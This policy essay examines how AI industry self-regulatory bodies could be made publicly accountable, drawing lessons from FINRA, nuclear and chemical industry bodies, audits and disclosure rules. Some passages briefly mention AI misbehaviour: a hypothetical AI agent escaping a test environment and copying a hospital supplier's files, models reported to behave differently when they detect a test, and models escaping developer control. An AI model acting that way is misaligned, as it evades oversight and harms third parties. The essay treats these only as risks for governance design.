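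FINRA recently asked two outside experts, one of them a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement. They made 24 recommendations, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). One would let firms challenge FINRA's document demands before a neutral decision-maker. Morrison Foerster's *FINRA Enforcement Review Recommends Greater Process, Transparency, and Proportionality* notes that the review does not call for less enforcement. The safeguards in these summaries mainly protect the firms under investigation. Those firms have lawyers and a strong reason to press for fair treatment, while investors as a group have neither.

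### The fight over FINRA's board

FINRA's public majority grew out of a scandal that outsiders uncovered. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and reported in 1994 that, for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as 1/8 or 3/8. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was therefore at least a quarter of a dollar, which investors paid on every trade. Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers were colluding. Many dealers began using odd eighths soon after newspapers reported the findings.

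FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned Nasdaq and regulated its dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to enforce its rules adequately and that dealers had undue influence over it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). NASD agreed to 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation on its board.

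FINRA's board now has 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulator. FINRA reserves seven of the industry seats for firms of particular sizes, including three for small firms, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). These reserved seats matter for SAFA because smaller AI companies fear that the largest developers would write the rules alone.

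On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority. The official filing is SR-FINRA-2026-024, and the SEC took comments on it until 4 December. The proposal would make these changes, as Bureaucracy Times describes them:

| | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the board, including the chief executive | 16 to 25 | 13 to 20 |
| Majority among the other governors | Public | Industry, by one or two seats |
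| Public share of those seats | 11 of 21, or 52% | 42% to 47% |
| Longest continuous service | Six years | Nine years |
| Executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees | No industry majority | Industry majority allowed |
| Audit committee | Public majority | Public majority |

FINRA argues that circumstances have changed since 1996. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns the market it polices. Professional staff decide whom to charge, member firms have no part in some of its hearings, and the SEC supervises all of FINRA's work. FINRA also says the new board would be more efficient and make better use of industry expertise.

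The NASD's most serious conflict of interest was that it both owned and regulated the Nasdaq market. But the SEC also found in 1996 that brokerage firms had too much influence over the NASD, and its successor, FINRA, still regulates the firms that fund it. Control of FINRA's nominating committee may matter more than the number of industry seats on the board. According to FINRA, the board appoints public governors from candidates the committee proposes. Under the new rules, the industry could hold a majority on both, and so choose the people who are meant to represent the public.

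The SEC had not announced a decision by the time comments closed. FINRA is separately asking the SEC to release it from the part of the 1996 order that covers the board. FINRA had to publish its plan, give reasons and wait for a public official's consent, whereas SAFA's founders could make the same change at a private meeting.

### What AI companies did with their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and report publicly on what their models can do. The commitments included no monitoring or penalties.

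Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how well the companies had kept these promises. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the full team settled the rest.

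The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. But each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

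The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This is the best evidence so far that the Forum might improve its members' conduct, but the gap has other explanations. Forum membership itself helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, though that point accounts for only about three of the 34 percentage points between the groups. A bigger problem is that all six members belonged to the first group of signatories and are among the largest or best-funded developers. The only other company in that group, Inflection, scored 37%, but it is a poor comparison because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

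King and Lenox had ten years of data, so they could see whether members of Responsible Care improved faster after joining. Wang and colleagues have data from only one point in time, so they cannot tell whether companies changed their conduct because of the commitments or the Forum. They recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did differently.

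Shared technical systems did somewhat better. The eight companies that build models for generating images and sound averaged 84% on commitments to label AI-made images and sound. Six of them sit on C2PA's steering committee, and many follow its standard. It is easier to check whether a company has joined a system that marks files than whether it has kept a general promise to take safety seriously. Such a system also benefits companies that sell creative tools or carry the news.

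Newer evidence on openness is less encouraging. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta, a Forum member, fell from 60 to 31. Some questions changed between the two years, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Google, another member, released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its promises, and the Forum imposed no public penalty.

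### The conditions that mattered, and which AI bodies meet them

Four differences between INPO, Responsible Care and FINRA seem to explain much of how well each has worked. Three cases are too few to show which difference matters most, but a regulator backed both of the more effective bodies.

| Body | Regulator behind it | Members suffer from one member's accident | Penalties | Outsiders can measure results |
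|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | NRC, which can close a plant | Yes, through liability law, insurance and public opinion | Peer pressure and higher premiums | Partly; plant events are public, ratings are not |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | For pollution law, but not for its codes | Mainly through reputation | None in practice | Yes, from public pollution data |
| FINRA | SEC | Only slightly | Fines, bars and expulsion | Partly, from disciplinary records |
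| Frontier Model Forum | None | Partly, through reputation and new laws | None that it has made public | Hardly |
| SAFA, as planned | None | As for the Forum | Undecided | Unknown |
| C2PA | None | Yes, since a forgery can damage trust in every label | Can stop trusting a certificate issuer | Partly; the standard and list of issuers are public |

The AI bodies lack a regulator with settled powers. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 in June was a single intervention under export-control law. At Peach Bottom, by contrast, the NRC had inspectors on site and a set of published rules, and the company knew what it had to do to reopen the plant. The Californian and European reporting laws give the Forum's members some public duty alongside their private exchange, but neither law puts the Forum itself under supervision.

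AI companies also share less of one another's risk than nuclear utilities do. Utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so a shutdown in Pennsylvania won no customers for a utility in Georgia. When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline, its rivals could benefit. A very serious accident might bring strict rules for every AI company, which gives them a common interest in preventing one. But no law makes AI developers help pay for one another's accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for reactor operators.

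The oil industry faced the same difficulty after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. In its 2011 report, the presidential commission on the disaster recommended a safety institute modelled partly on INPO, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology in ways that nuclear utilities do not. The commission also thought the industry's main trade association could not do the job because the association lobbied for the same companies. The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, which puts it in a better position. SAFA's founders have not said whether SAFA would lobby.

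C2PA has the strongest penalty of the AI bodies, because it can drop an issuer from its list. The penalty works because the standard is useful only to companies that others trust. A safety rule has no such built-in penalty, since customers can keep using a model whose developer ignores the rule.

Outside measurement is the condition that AI bodies could most easily meet, but they have made little progress on it. Independent laboratories already test released models, and those results could eventually show whether members of a body do better than other companies. But outsiders lack a public count of what goes wrong. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due from January 2027, but it will not name the companies. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other companies only because the government published the chemical releases of each named factory.

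## What would make AI industry bodies answerable without stopping useful cooperation?

Six changes could make AI industry bodies more answerable to the public, and other industries have tried something like each of them. The changes solve different problems. Opening a body's papers to the public, for example, does not change who writes its rules. All six take money or time, and some might make companies less willing to warn each other about dangers.

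### Filing the rules with a public agency

The Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), a small American exchange for companies that want patient investors, has asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require an annual independent examination of a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reporting on them, as a condition of listing.

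US law treats an exchange as a self-regulatory organisation, so LTSE can't simply announce a rule like this. It has to follow a set route:

1. LTSE files the text and its reasons with the SEC, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.
2. The SEC publishes the filing and invites comments. LTSE filed an earlier set of listing standards on 25 June 2019, and the notice is dated 8 July, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change to Adopt Rule 14.425* (2019) shows. A filing on market makers in June 2026 also took 13 days, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend its Rules* (2026).
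3. Anyone can write in, and the SEC keeps the comments in a public file.
4. The SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a longer review, normally within 45 days of publication. The longer review can bring the total to 240 days.
5. Someone harmed by the decision can challenge it in a federal appeals court.

LTSE's 2019 standards required listed companies to write and publish policies on their long-term plans. IR Magazine reported that the Council of Institutional Investors welcomed the standards, and the SEC approved them, according to LTSE's *Listing Standards*. As with FINRA's rules, some filings get much less scrutiny. Nine of the ten changes that LTSE's *Rule Filings* lists as approved or immediately effective between June and August 2025 concerned fees.

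This route closes the legal gap more directly than any voluntary promise. An industry can still write rules in its own favour, but critics get a text, a deadline and someone who must decide. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the Institute of Internal Auditors used this route in September 2026 to ask the SEC to reject a New York Stock Exchange plan that would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit function.

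An exchange's standards apply only to companies that choose to list there. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), so LTSE's standards would not bind it unless it also listed on LTSE. Exchanges also compete by relaxing their rules. The new Texas Stock Exchange plans to win business from its larger rivals by giving companies more freedom to issue shares with extra votes, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Texas Stock Exchange Sets IPO Rules to Challenge NYSE and Nasdaq* (2026). LTSE's standards would have much more effect if Nasdaq adopted them.

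They might not survive a lawsuit either. In December 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans voted nine to eight to strike down an SEC-approved Nasdaq rule that made companies disclose the diversity of their boards or explain why it was lacking. The court held that the rule was not related to the purposes of the 1934 Act. LTSE could answer that an AI accident can ruin shareholders. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to AI incidents, based on "materiality", the test of whether information would matter to a reasonable investor. It draws on cybersecurity, where a 2023 SEC rule gives listed companies four business days to disclose an attack once they judge it material.

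Materiality has the advantage of applying on every stock exchange, but it is the wrong test for some AI risks. A flaw that could help one person grow a dangerous virus might not affect the share price until somebody used it.

SAFA, the planned self-regulator, has no agency to file its rules with, so Congress would have to name one. The main drawback would be delay, since a body that revised its tests every quarter could not wait 240 days for approval each time. The agency could reduce the delay by approving the method and the safety thresholds and letting the body replace individual test questions.

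### Paying separately for standards, tools and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues, whose Council on Foreign Relations article set out the unresolved questions about a FINRA-style body, want to split its work into three parts. One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", with funding only from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Evaluators would be separate from both. The proposal aims to stop members from biasing decisions, so it addresses capture but does little about secrecy.

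Writing specifications need not be expensive, because it takes experts and meetings. The companies would still buy the large amounts of computing power needed to test frontier models.

The closest precedent is in accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts and separate firms audit the accounts. The board used to depend partly on donations from companies and accounting firms. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, a compulsory levy on listed companies has funded it. The money still comes from industry, but no company can threaten to withhold it. A levy may be more realistic for AI than finding neutral donors, because some of the people who fund AI safety also invest in AI. For example, Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's larger individual donors, led an early investment round in Anthropic.

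The harder problem is that the three jobs overlap. As MLCommons's choice of reference models showed, the people who build a test also decide much of what "safe" means. An independent group could write a specification that forbids models from giving "substantial" help with a biological weapon, and an industry-funded team could then decide what counts as substantial by choosing the test questions. The specification writers would need the right to approve the tests and enough technical staff to evaluate them.

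### Openness in layers

An industry body can publish its decisions without publishing everything it knows. It could release its membership list, agendas, votes, dissents and totals immediately, hold sensitive findings until they are safe to release, and give a public auditor access to all its records.

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee already works roughly like this. It announces each decision the same day with the members' votes, publishes minutes three weeks later and releases full transcripts after about five years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, gives a firm 12 months to fix problems with its quality controls and publishes its criticisms of them only if the firm has not done so.

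Suppose a developer's AI agent gets out of a test environment and copies files from a company that supplies hospitals, and the developer reports this to SAFA. SAFA could divide the report as follows:

| Part of the report | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|
| Type of incident, date and severity rating | The public, at once |
| How members voted on the rating, and the dissenters' reasons | The public, at once, without technical details that would help an attacker |
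| What the agent took | The supplier, at once |
| The developer's name | The public, after 90 days, or sooner if people need to protect themselves |
| How the agent got out | Other developers, at once; the public, once the developers have fixed the flaw |
| The supplier's name | The public, if the supplier agrees or the law requires it |
| Interview notes and engineers' names | The public auditor only |

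Withholding the developer's name for 90 days is a compromise. Naming developers immediately would punish the companies that report most honestly, but never naming them would prevent the kind of comparison King and Lenox made between chemical companies. The exception matters most when the stolen files include patients' records.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be a natural auditor. FOIA does not apply to GAO because it belongs to the legislative branch, so a company could give it a document without making that document subject to FOIA requests, though GAO has its own rules on releasing records. Congress would have to give GAO access to a private body, but SAFA's founders could write the rest of the scheme into their charter without a new law.

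Publishing these records mainly addresses the charge of secrecy. It would also help outsiders judge the other charges, since votes and dissents show whether members are making real choices and whose interests prevail. However, it would require staff to sort and edit documents, and it could expose individual members of small bodies. If SAFA had three members and announced that one had dissented, the dissenter's rivals would probably guess which one it was.

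### Would companies share less?

The main objection to openness of any kind is that people who expect an audience become guarded. The Federal Reserve provides unusually good evidence on this, because members of its Open Market Committee (FOMC) learned in 1993 that transcripts of their past meetings existed, and soon agreed to publish future ones. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. Less experienced members, who had the most reason to worry about their reputations, came better prepared and cited more data, but took less part in debate. The paper concluded that the benefit was probably larger than the loss.

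That finding supports delayed publication of debates, but central bankers have to attend their own meetings, while a company can decline to report an incident. Aviation is a closer comparison. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots to report hazards. Pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, and in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names before adding reports to a public, searchable database, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has collected more than a million reports, so publishing the contents did not stop pilots from reporting, but who received the reports and whether they carried names evidently mattered. AI companies would be harder to disguise, since a detailed account of an incident would often identify the model.

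The closest evidence on AI companies comes from a voluntary scheme created by the G7 countries. Companies answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 organisations had taken part by late November 2025. The scheme set no length or format, so the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some described a whole company while others mixed company policies with details of particular models. This freedom attracted very different participants but made their answers hard to compare. In separate interviews, University of Tokyo researchers heard objections to the idea of scoring the reports.

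Companies will apparently publish a lot about themselves if nobody ranks them. The study can't show what they would do under a legal duty to publish, because every participant volunteered.

Disclosure can also discourage people from looking for problems. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, and David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients. A developer that had to publish every dangerous ability it found might test for fewer of them. The remedy is to require developers to run the tests as well as publish the results.

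The objection also assumes that companies are candid now. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor: Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, points to scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew of the problem well before outsiders did. He argues that companies often suppress failures when they can. If so, a rule that somewhat reduced voluntary sharing could still reveal more information overall. Nuclear utilities also cooperated with INPO even though event reports were public.

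### Independent auditors

Auditors could check material that companies will never publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The experts would examine the inner workings of models, training methods, the allocation of computing power and records of company decisions, and they would interview staff. A few of them could review the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

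The proposal grades audits by how much an outsider can rely on them:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice; proposed as the minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
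| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller check of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit would cover models that a company uses only internally, and its conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed. Ball, who proposed private certifiers, also argues that oversight should apply to the company rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a rule about "the model" soon goes out of date.

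The public would read a summary or edited version of each audit, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report. Audits therefore address secrecy only indirectly, since the public has to trust someone who has read them in full. They help more directly in showing whether the public is worse off, because they test whether safeguards work. But because these audits examine developers, they would not show whether SAFA had set a threshold too high unless somebody also audited SAFA.

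The weak point of audits is that the companies being audited pay for them. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work for the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

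An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it could matter who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the readings clustered just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The reform worked partly because an inspector can return with the same instrument and measure again. AI auditors don't have such a reliable instrument, and there are too few of them for random assignment to mean much yet.

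The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. That would remove SAFA's power to license the auditors who examine its founders. Such a body can be compromised too. A PCAOB staff member who moved to the accounting firm KPMG took confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check, and KPMG used them to revise its files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

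Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that already evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from the market it would create. They also know better than most what companies refuse to show evaluators. Even an honest auditor with full access might be misled. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test.

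### Records laws for private bodies

Legislatures can extend public-records law to a private body by name. In 2011 the UK government did this to the Association of Chief Police Officers, a private company through which police chiefs agreed national policies. The government also extended the law to the organisation that handles university applications, but only for its admissions work. South African law lets people request records from any private body if they need them to exercise or protect a right.

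A similar American law could apply to an industry body once a government adopts its standards or relies on its certificates. That would be clearer than the functional-equivalence test in states such as Connecticut, where a court decides after the event whether the law covers a body. It would fully answer the complaint about legal reach, but the body would have to pay for a records office and some litigation.

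A law allowing people to request these bodies' records would reveal less than its supporters might hope. Exemptions for trade secrets would still protect most technical reports, so requesters would mainly gain minutes, drafts, votes and correspondence. A body could publish these documents voluntarily under a layered scheme, but a law would prevent it from stopping when the contents became embarrassing.

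Companies could also respond by dissolving the body and talking informally, which would leave no minutes to request. American courts also protect private associations from some compelled disclosure. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities tell the state who their major donors were. A law covering only bodies whose rules the government uses would be easier to defend than one covering every trade association.

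### Moving the decisions into government

Congress could have a public agency set safety thresholds. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modelled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal supervisors do at the largest banks.

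This is the only one of the six that takes consequential decisions away from the industry body. Administrative law would then apply to binding rules, and a dangerous model could be taken off the market.

The effect would depend on the powers Congress granted. Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A high bar protects companies from arbitrary bans, but imminence is hard to prove before release, when nobody has yet tried to misuse the model.

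Government agencies have difficulty hiring AI experts, though the UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023, has recruited researchers from leading AI companies. An agency that can't hire enough experts tends to hand the work back to industry, and may then be formally responsible for decisions that company engineers make. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

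Some supporters of regulation share opponents' worry that it will be too slow. Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, which is one reason he favours competing certifiers. But competition between stock exchanges suggests that competing certifiers could become lenient. Ball includes safeguards against that, but they depend on the government being willing to withdraw a certifier's licence.

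People on every side worry about political control of an AI agency, and the CFPB's reversal on medical debt and the Commerce Department's sudden action against Fable 5 show why. The agency might be lax under a president who dismisses the risks and punitive toward a company that has quarrelled with the White House. Fixed terms for its leaders would help, but courts have become less willing to protect officials from dismissal by the president. A private body is harder for a president to take over, which is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the work outside government.

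### How the options compare

| Proposal | Part of the "hidden hub" claim it addresses | Can it start without a new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing rules with an agency | Open-government law does not reach the decisions | Yes for a stock exchange, no for SAFA |
| Separate funding | Members tilt the decisions | Yes, unless a levy pays for it |
| Openness in layers | Outsiders cannot see the decisions | Yes, except for the public auditor |
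| Independent audits | The public may be worse off | Yes, but a pooled payment scheme probably needs one |
| Records law for private bodies | Open-government law does not reach the decisions | No |
| A public agency | All four, if it has the staff and powers | No |

No bill on SAFA is close to passing, so the options that need no new law deserve attention first. Governments can promote them through their own purchasing. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing, and a health department that buys a model could also require its developer to belong only to industry bodies that publish their votes.

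Layered openness looks like the best place to start because it takes little effort and keeps the details of dangerous flaws private. But the body itself would decide what counts as sensitive, and it could give that label to an awkward finding. An outside auditor would fix this by checking those decisions, so the two proposals work much better together. Neither would give outsiders the power to change a bad threshold. That would still require an agency that can refuse to approve it.
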